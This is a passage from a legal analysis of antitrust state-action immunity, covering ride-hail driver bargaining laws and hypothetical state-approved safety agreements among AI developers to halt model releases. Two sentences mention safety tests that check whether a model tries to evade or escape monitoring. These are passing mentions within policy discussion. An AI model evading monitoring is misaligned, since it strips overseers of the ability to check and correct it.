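California and Illinois cover ride-hail companies in order of size, measured by number of rides, until the covered companies account for at least 95 percent of all rides. Companies with 80 percent of rides can then approve an agreement that binds every covered company, including any that voted against it. In California the approving companies must include the two largest, while Illinois requires at least two companies to approve if they do not bargain through an association.

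Suppose Uber had 65 percent of rides, Lyft 28 percent and a third company 5 percent. The law would cover the third company because Uber and Lyft together fall short of 95 percent, but those two could approve a contract without its consent. If they accepted a benefits fund that the smaller company could not afford, drivers and the two leaders would gain. A company outside the 95 percent could also grow enough to be covered partway through a contract and have to accept terms that its larger rivals had negotiated.

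California's statute requires an arbitrator to consider whether an agreement would discriminate against small companies or newcomers. The general counsel's competition test also applies to agreements reached without an arbitrator. If a newcomer persuades a court to exempt it from part of an agreement, the board must start emergency negotiations within three business days. If those fail, the union or a company that did not object can cancel the whole agreement.

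Illinois has no comparable procedure and does not tell the arbitrator to consider newcomers. Massachusetts applies its terms to every company in the industry, but a company with fewer than 50 drivers can only send the arbitrator a written submission. A smaller company would therefore be a more sympathetic plaintiff than Uber was in Seattle. It could argue that its two largest competitors had used a union contract to raise its costs, which is a familiar antitrust complaint. It would still lose if a state official had considered that effect and approved the terms.

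### Bargaining so far

Massachusetts is furthest ahead. The state's Department of Labor Relations certified the App Drivers Union in May 2026 to represent almost 70,000 drivers (Route Fifty, 2026, *Massachusetts establishes nation's first union for ride-hailing drivers*). Negotiations began in August (Adame, 2026, *Massachusetts rideshare drivers rally for fair contract, higher wages*), but by mid-November union leaders were complaining that Uber and Lyft lacked urgency. One disagreement was over how the companies remove drivers from their apps (Solis, 2026, *Rideshare drivers plan rally amid Uber, Lyft contract talks*). Thousands attended a rally in the Dorchester area of Boston on 17 November, according to CBS News' *Massachusetts Uber and Lyft drivers demand better pay, protections* (2026).

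Under the law, either side can request a mediator once 180 days have passed since certification, a period that ended in November. After 30 days of mediation, either side can seek arbitration, but the state must first hold an election in which drivers with at least 100 trips in the previous quarter choose between sending the dispute to an arbitrator and removing the union. The companies could therefore benefit from delay if frustrated drivers blamed the union for it.

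In California, the Public Employment Relations Board certified the California Gig Workers Union on 9 September 2026, after more than 30 percent of active drivers had signed in support. Supporters put the number of drivers in the state at about 800,000. Song (2026), in *California Rideshare Union Recognized*, reported that talks would begin soon. Neither side can force the other into mediation until 210 days after the first request to bargain, which means April 2027 at the earliest. Arbitration and state review would follow.

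Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's driver-bargaining law on 7 August 2026 (Capitol News Illinois, 2026). A union can use only signatures it collects after the law takes effect. Supporters say the law will cover about 100,000 drivers.

### Why nobody seems to have sued

No antitrust suit appears to have been filed against any of the three laws by early December 2026, although a new complaint can go unreported for a while. The companies do not seem to be waiting for a case to become ripe, because a duty to hand over driver lists was enough to let them sue in Seattle, and companies in Massachusetts and California have had similar duties without challenging them.

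The companies' support explains part of this, most clearly in California. The office of the Governor of California (2025) announced the bargaining bill as part of an "agreement", and the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, promised drivers better pay and passengers cheaper Uber and Lyft rides. Uber and Lyft backed the deal, which also reduced the insurance they had to carry. According to a California Legislature analysis, the bill's source was the California branch of the Service Employees International Union, which usually opposes the companies. The companies also kept control of their prices, and no arbitrator can impose a raise on them.

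The text of the Illinois Act suggests a similar trade. As long as a company complies with the Act in good faith, the state treats it as having satisfied more than 30 state employment statutes, including those on the minimum wage, paid leave and unemployment insurance. This protection lapses after five years unless the state has approved an agreement, which gives companies a reason to reach one. The Act also immediately bars Chicago and other local governments from regulating drivers' labour relations, and bars them from regulating drivers' earnings once an agreement takes effect.

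In return, the companies pay for part of the system. Beecher Local's *Nearly 100,000 Illinois Uber, Lyft drivers may soon be able to unionize* (2026) describes a fee of 4 cents a ride. The statute raises the fee to 20 cents after a union is certified and gives the union 16 cents of that. The companies may not pass the fee on to passengers.

The companies' support does not explain the lack of a lawsuit in Massachusetts so well. The state's ballot law contains none of these concessions, and it lets an arbitrator decide pay. If only a political bargain had kept Uber and Lyft out of court, they would have been most likely to sue in Massachusetts, but they began negotiating there instead. They may have expected to lose, since the law names the restraint, a state official reviews it, and the jockeys' case gives drivers a second defence. They may also prefer to see what a contract would cost them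 first.

Others could still challenge these laws. The federal agencies opposed Seattle's ordinance in 2017 and could do so again here. Drivers who object to the unions have a better chance of having their claims heard than the drivers in *Clark*, whose claims failed partly because no union had won majority support. A smaller ride-hail company could sue if a contract threatened its business.

A challenge to one of these laws as written would be difficult because a court would have to assume that the state would not conduct the review its own statute requires. A challenge to the first approved agreement would be stronger if there were no sign that the approving official had considered the price.

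## What the ruling implies for state-approved safety agreements among AI developers

Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Six days later, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products in violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' response that no such waiver exists.

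Only Congress can change the Sherman Act, but a state can try to bring an agreement within state-action immunity. The Seattle ruling gives a fairly good idea of how a court would respond.

Suppose three rival developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, agree not to release any model that scores above a fixed level on a capability index until it passes tests they designed together. The tests check whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon and whether it tries to evade monitoring. A state legislature likes the plan and wants to protect the developers from antitrust suits.

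### Laws that regulate developers one at a time

No state appears to have authorised a safety agreement among AI developers. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires a large developer to publish its framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Winshell reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, and Alder can comply with both laws without speaking to Birch or Cedar.

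A court that found no authority for driver bargaining in Washington's "any other requirements" clause would be unlikely to find authority in SB 53 for the three developers to halt releases jointly. The developers might point out that SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and that companies can hardly reach a consensus without talking. But that provision only requires them to describe common practice and does not authorize them to restrain releases.

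The closest thing to a state proposal came in September 2026, when AI policy leaders from the same three states called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". Developers would negotiate shared timelines with policymakers, and independent third parties would verify compliance, according to Mills's *AI Regulation Push Demands Verified Development Pacing* (2026). If rivals accepted a common timeline in those talks, they would still be agreeing with each other, so a state would have to authorise and supervise the agreement properly for immunity to apply.

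Congress might also stop states from acting. A House draft in June 2026 would have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. States were still regulating AI that month despite President Trump's warning, ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### Testing together and stopping together

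The Seattle case began from the assumption that joint bargaining over pay was a per se antitrust violation. Safety agreements vary more, and some probably need no immunity.

If Alder, Birch and Cedar only built tests together, a court would probably apply the rule of reason and uphold the arrangement, because they could still compete on price, quality and release dates, and customers would learn more about what they were buying. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures, and companies that notify the government in advance risk only actual damages instead of triple. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, has asked federal agencies to presume that AI ventures limited to research, testing and validation are good for competition. The Act does not cover agreements that restrict how members market their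 own products, so it could protect the shared tests but not a promise to hold back a model.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a danger test pauses work on it, other developers pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the model meets set safety thresholds. The promise to pause creates the antitrust risk. Felstead explains that competitors who agree to stop developing and releasing products are, in form, limiting output, which courts usually condemn per se, as they do price-fixing.

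The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers bind themselves. Felstead sees little risk if each developer decides independently whether to pause, because section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. Separate contracts with a common auditor are easier to defend than a formal pact, but one developer's failed test would still hold back another's product. The commitments, verification and penalties for defectors that would make a pause effective would also prove that the developers had an agreement.

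| What the three developers do | Likely treatment under section 1 |
|---|---|
| Each delays its own models after its own tests | No agreement, so no violation |
| They build tests together, and each decides what to release | Rule of reason, and probably lawful |
| Each hires the same auditor, whose verdict stops releases | Uncertain |
| They promise each other to release nothing above the agreed score until it passes | Uncertain, with a serious per se risk |
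| They stop all training above the agreed score, with no tests and no end date | Probably a per se violation |

The college football case would not help much with the fourth row, because developers, unlike rival teams, have competed for years without joint limits. Alder's lawyers would do better to compare the tests to a product safety standard, which courts usually judge under the rule of reason. The comparison is imperfect because many private standards let a company sell a product that fails them.

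A court might find the halt illegal even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Alder would be making nearly the same argument if it claimed that competition makes AI developers careless. It could argue instead that tested models are better products and that customers would not trust untested ones, which is a benefit to competition that a court can weigh. That argument would be fairly convincing for a model that leaks its users' data, but less so for one that helps a stranger make a weapon, because the victims are not the customers.

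Under *Rice*, a challenge to a state law's text fails unless the conduct the law authorises is illegal in every case. A law that authorised only shared testing would therefore survive without immunity. A law authorising joint halts might also survive if a court thought some halts should be judged under the rule of reason. But the developers could still lose a suit over their own agreement, so they would want immunity even if the law could survive without it.

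### Three imagined statutes

The first hypothetical statute lets a state AI office adopt requirements for the safe development and release of AI models, and the office uses this power to approve the three developers' agreement. A court following the Seattle panel would look for a provision letting the office displace competition over when models are released, and would find none. The tests' safety benefits would not matter, since the panel did not ask whether better-paid drivers drive more safely. The federal agencies' warning about taxi tyres also applies, because an office that could approve joint limits on releases for safety could also approve joint subscription prices, on the theory that richer developers do more safety research.

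The same statute would probably be enough if the office wrote the rule itself. If the office ordered every developer to pass the tests before releasing a model above the chosen score, Alder, Birch and Cedar would not have made an agreement, and under *Fisher* there would be no section 1 violation. Felstead makes a similar point about Congress, that obeying a binding legal mandate is not a conspiracy. A state willing to choose the tests therefore doesn't need to give anyone immunity. Leaving the choice to developers is attractive mainly because they know their models better and can revise the tests faster.

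The second statute adds a declaration that developers who cooperate on safety are not liable under federal antitrust law. A similar clause in Washington's taxi statutes did not protect Seattle over a fee the statutes never mentioned. Mondaq's *Can States Grant Federal Antitrust Immunity*, a legal analysis that considers California's driver-bargaining law preempted, reads the ruling to mean that such a declaration cannot replace "a true regulatory program". It also cites a footnote in which the panel refused to presume that the ordinance was safe from preemption, because state-action immunity is itself a defence to preemption. A state defending the second statute should not expect that presumption either.

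The declaration might satisfy the clear-articulation requirement if it named the restraint, for example by exempting "agreements among developers to delay the release of AI models". The developers would still lack immunity, because no official would have examined what they agreed to. The wine scheme in *Midcal* failed for the same reason.

The third statute declares a policy of displacing competition over release timing when a model could cause catastrophic harm. It lets developers agree on tests and delays for that purpose, but no agreement takes effect until the AI office approves it in writing. The new driver-bargaining laws follow the same pattern and would be sensible models for drafting. Because the third statute authorises the restraint itself, immunity depends on whether the office actively supervises the agreements. In the Ninth Circuit, a city could not supervise them in the office's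 place, so San Francisco could not run the scheme on California's behalf.

| Imagined statute | Clear articulation | Active supervision | Is the agreement immune? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General power over AI safety | No | Possible, but not enough alone | No |
| The same power, with a declaration of immunity | Probably not, unless it names the agreements | None required | No |
| Express authority, with state approval of each agreement | Yes | Yes, if the office examines the substance | Probably |

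Most of the people waiting for the delayed models would live outside the approving state and have no vote in it. The same was true of the customers in *Parker*, because California shipped nearly all its raisins out of state, but the Supreme Court still upheld the programme.

### What the office would have to approve

The state could not simply copy the leading federal proposal. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would exempt agreements to delay or limit the release, training or testing of AI if their exclusive purpose is to reduce listed security risks. Developers must first send the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction, but they do not have to wait for an answer. If someone sues, the developers must prove good faith and an exclusive safety purpose, and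 the Attorney General can seek an injunction if the delay would probably increase the risks overall.

Congress can do this because it is creating an exception to its own statute. If a state enacted the same text, the agreement would take effect without any official approving it, much like the title insurers' rates in *Ticor*. To confer immunity, a state would have to replace the notice with an application and require an official to decide on it.

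Approving the agreement once might not be enough. Suppose the office approves the tests in January, and in April the developers replace them with harder ones that Cedar's new model fails. The April tests are a new restraint that no official has reviewed. Developers will want to revise tests often, because models improve quickly and can learn to recognise old tests. The statute could let the office approve a range of permitted changes in advance, but the wider the range, the less the state would have decided.

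Decisions about individual models raise the same problem. If a committee from Alder and Birch decides that Cedar's model has failed a test, two competitors have kept a third off the market. The doctors in *Patrick v. Burget* had no immunity for their peer-review decisions about a competitor, because no state official reviewed those decisions. The office should therefore hear appeals from developers whose models fail, or have its own evaluators run the tests. If it borrowed evaluators from the developers, competitors would still be making the decisions, as they were on North Carolina's dental board.

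To design tests for unreleased models, the developers might also have to tell each other what those models can do and when they will be ready, which would help each of them set prices and time its own releases. The Senate bill requires firms that receive information to have reasonable controls on its use for other purposes. A state could add the same condition and have the office check compliance, but the authorisation would still not cover an understanding about prices.

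### The trouble with 10^26

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both identify the most powerful models partly by a threshold of 10^26 operations used in training. A legislature that wanted to authorise agreements about "frontier models" might well borrow that definition.

In December 2026 the definition began to look inadequate. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's record of how well its base models predict text. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance benchmarks, used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to the summary in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold, and Anthropic's figure includes them too, as backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. A reply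 there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar have trained equally capable models with different amounts of computing, and the third statute authorises agreements only about models trained with more than a set amount.

| Developer | Operations used in training | Covered at 10^26? | Covered at 10^25? |
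|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Birch | 8 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Cedar | 4 × 10^25 | No | Yes |

At a threshold of 10^26, the statute covers only Alder's model. Birch and Cedar have promised to hold back models it doesn't cover, so the state's approval would not protect them, just as Washington's power over fares did not protect bargaining over Uber's commission. Setting the threshold too high in an immunity law leaves developers who relied on the statute open to damages, in addition to leaving some models unregulated as it would in an ordinary safety law.

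Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the regulatory threshold to 10^25 FLOPs. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said that 10^26 alone could miss capable models and that the company had called SB 53's figure a starting point. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

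A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover all three developers in the example, but perhaps not for long. If better algorithms let Cedar match its current model using a fifth of the computing, the next version would need 8 × 10^24 operations and fall below the threshold. A lower threshold also has a drawback in an immunity law that it doesn't have in a transparency law. Under SB 53, a harmless model above the threshold might need only a little more paperwork, but under the third statute its developer could agree with rivals to keep it off the market.

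Other single measures have similar faults. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. But reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing that loss. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities and its reasoning model o3 scored 149, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining loss. A limit set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Such comparisons are rough because developers measure loss on different data.

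Kaplan also warns that limiting pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might add risks of its own. Anthropic's proposal combines tests of a finished model's capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring, and AI's share of the work in building new systems. These describe the danger better but are difficult to write into a statute. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation group METR, found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

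For immunity to apply, the legislature has to identify the competition it wants to displace, but under *Southern Motor Carriers* it can leave details such as a numerical threshold to an agency. The statute could authorise agreements to delay models that pose listed dangers, as the Senate bill does with six categories of risk, and let the AI office decide which measures identify those models. SB 53 is less flexible because California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

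### Who would sue, and for how much

The September class action shows that AI subscribers are the most likely plaintiffs. The consumers in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* argue that a slowdown reduces the value of their paid AI subscriptions, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* (2026). They are seeking triple damages and an injunction in the Northern District of California, where the Seattle ruling binds trial judges.

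The plaintiffs' complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents. Two days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would not wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day, a colleague confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan explains that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's remark about a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. That seems somewhat unfair to a company that asked for permission, but the statements are still evidence of contact between rivals. They may not prove an agreement, because executives can endorse the same idea without promising each other anything.

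A rival developer outside the agreement would have less reason to sue, because it could release its own model while Alder, Birch and Cedar waited. It would have a better case if the three persuaded cloud companies to refuse service to anyone whose models had not passed their tests. State attorneys general could also sue, and Felstead notes that federal enforcement policy does not bind them.

Seattle never risked damages, because a 1984 federal law bars antitrust damages against local governments. Private developers have no such protection. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar have ten million subscribers between them, and a jury finds that a three-month delay made each subscription worth $2 less in each of those months. The loss would be $60 million, and the court would triple it to $180 million. Each developer would be liable for the whole amount, so Cedar might have to pay all of it.

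A weak statute could have worse consequences for AI developers than it had for Seattle. When the Seattle ordinance failed, the city lost a programme that had not started. If a court decided that the AI office had approved the halt without reading the tests, the developers could owe damages for the months in which they had relied on the state's approval. A careful general counsel would therefore want evidence of a thorough review as well as the office's signature.

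State-action immunity also protects only against federal antitrust law. California could exempt the agreement from its own antitrust statute, but subscribers elsewhere might sue under their own states' laws. Congress could override those laws through a federal exemption, which no single state has the power to do.

### Whether officials could judge the tests

Seattle's finance director would have had to decide whether a lower commission kept experienced drivers on the road, whereas the AI office would have to judge whether a set of tests measures a danger that may never have occurred, using evidence that the developers prefer to keep secret.

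For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed the evaluators internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up its research. It then redacted most of what they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure about it. A state official who read only the published report would know METR's conclusions but not most of the reasons for them.

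The AI office would need access at least as good as METR's, and staff who could use it. It could hire outside evaluators for the technical work, as long as a state official made the final decision. It would also need to keep a record of its reasons, because a court might later have to check that the review was real. That record would have to be confidential, since a public version would omit much of the evidence.

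Courts ask whether officials considered the merits of the private decision, not whether they were right, so the legal test is easier to pass than the technical one. In the example, the office might ask whether the tests detect help with biological weapons, how long a typical delay would last, and why the developers chose that passing score. If Alder and Birch already had models that passed and Cedar was about to release its first competitive one, an official without advanced training in machine learning could notice that, and the office should ask whether the score was meant to stop Cedar.

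### Cartels presented as safety, and cooperation that never happens

Businesses have often used safety standards to keep rivals out. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with recruits, who helped vote down a proposal to allow plastic conduit by 394 to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to shield a leading steel company from antitrust liability for its part in this. Companies can also agree to be less safe. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large US carmakers of conspiring not to compete over pollution controls, and they settled. Alder, Birch and Cedar could make a similar agreement that none of them would run tests stricter than the shared ones.

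Critics see this kind of danger in the AI companies' request for an exemption. The standfirst of Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request "a ruse", and the Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The leading developers would gain most from a slowdown that stopped others from catching up.

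In November 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce, which had sued Seattle, asked antitrust experts whether safety cooperation needed special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the federal agencies would help. One warned of "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another objected to any weighing of safety against lost competition, because the engineers' case arguably forbids it and the agencies have no expertise in it. State-action immunity avoids this last objection, since the state makes the trade-off and the federal court only checks that the state has made it.

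The argument against strict tests is that they stop useful cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, cites a 2025 joint evaluation in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested only models they had already released. It also cites the suggestion that antitrust concerns may have kept unreleased models out. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony from the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation, the copying of a model's abilities from its answers. The article comes from the Law Reform Institute, which advised the Senate bill's sponsors.

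Much of this evidence comes from companies or people who want the law changed, and the events of September 2026 complicate it. OpenAI worked with two rivals for weeks without an exemption, so fear of antitrust liability does not stop all cooperation. But the lawsuit followed within days, so the fear is reasonable.

The missing cooperation also consists largely of sharing information and testing models, which is probably lawful already. Doubt about the law discourages companies from it, and Lawfare argued in March 2026 that perceived risk alone can deter them. Guidance could reduce that doubt. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has asked the federal agencies for clear safe harbours, although these would not bind private plaintiffs. Relaxing the conditions for state-action immunity would add little, because shared testing does not depend on immunity.

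For joint halts, the main drawback of strictness is delay. California's process for reviewing a driver agreement can take 81 days. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months, so more than half a doubling could occur during a review that long, before the halt began. Each developer could hold back its own model in the meantime, but it would be relying on the others to do the same without their having promised to.

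A faster review is possible. According to ProMarket, the Justice Department issued expedited letters on cooperation among medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. In them, the department said only that it did not plan to sue, whereas a state would have to approve the restraint itself. Still, the Supreme Court has said that adequate supervision depends on the circumstances. A state could let its AI office approve a 30-day halt after a short written review of the danger and the tests, and require a full review before extending it.
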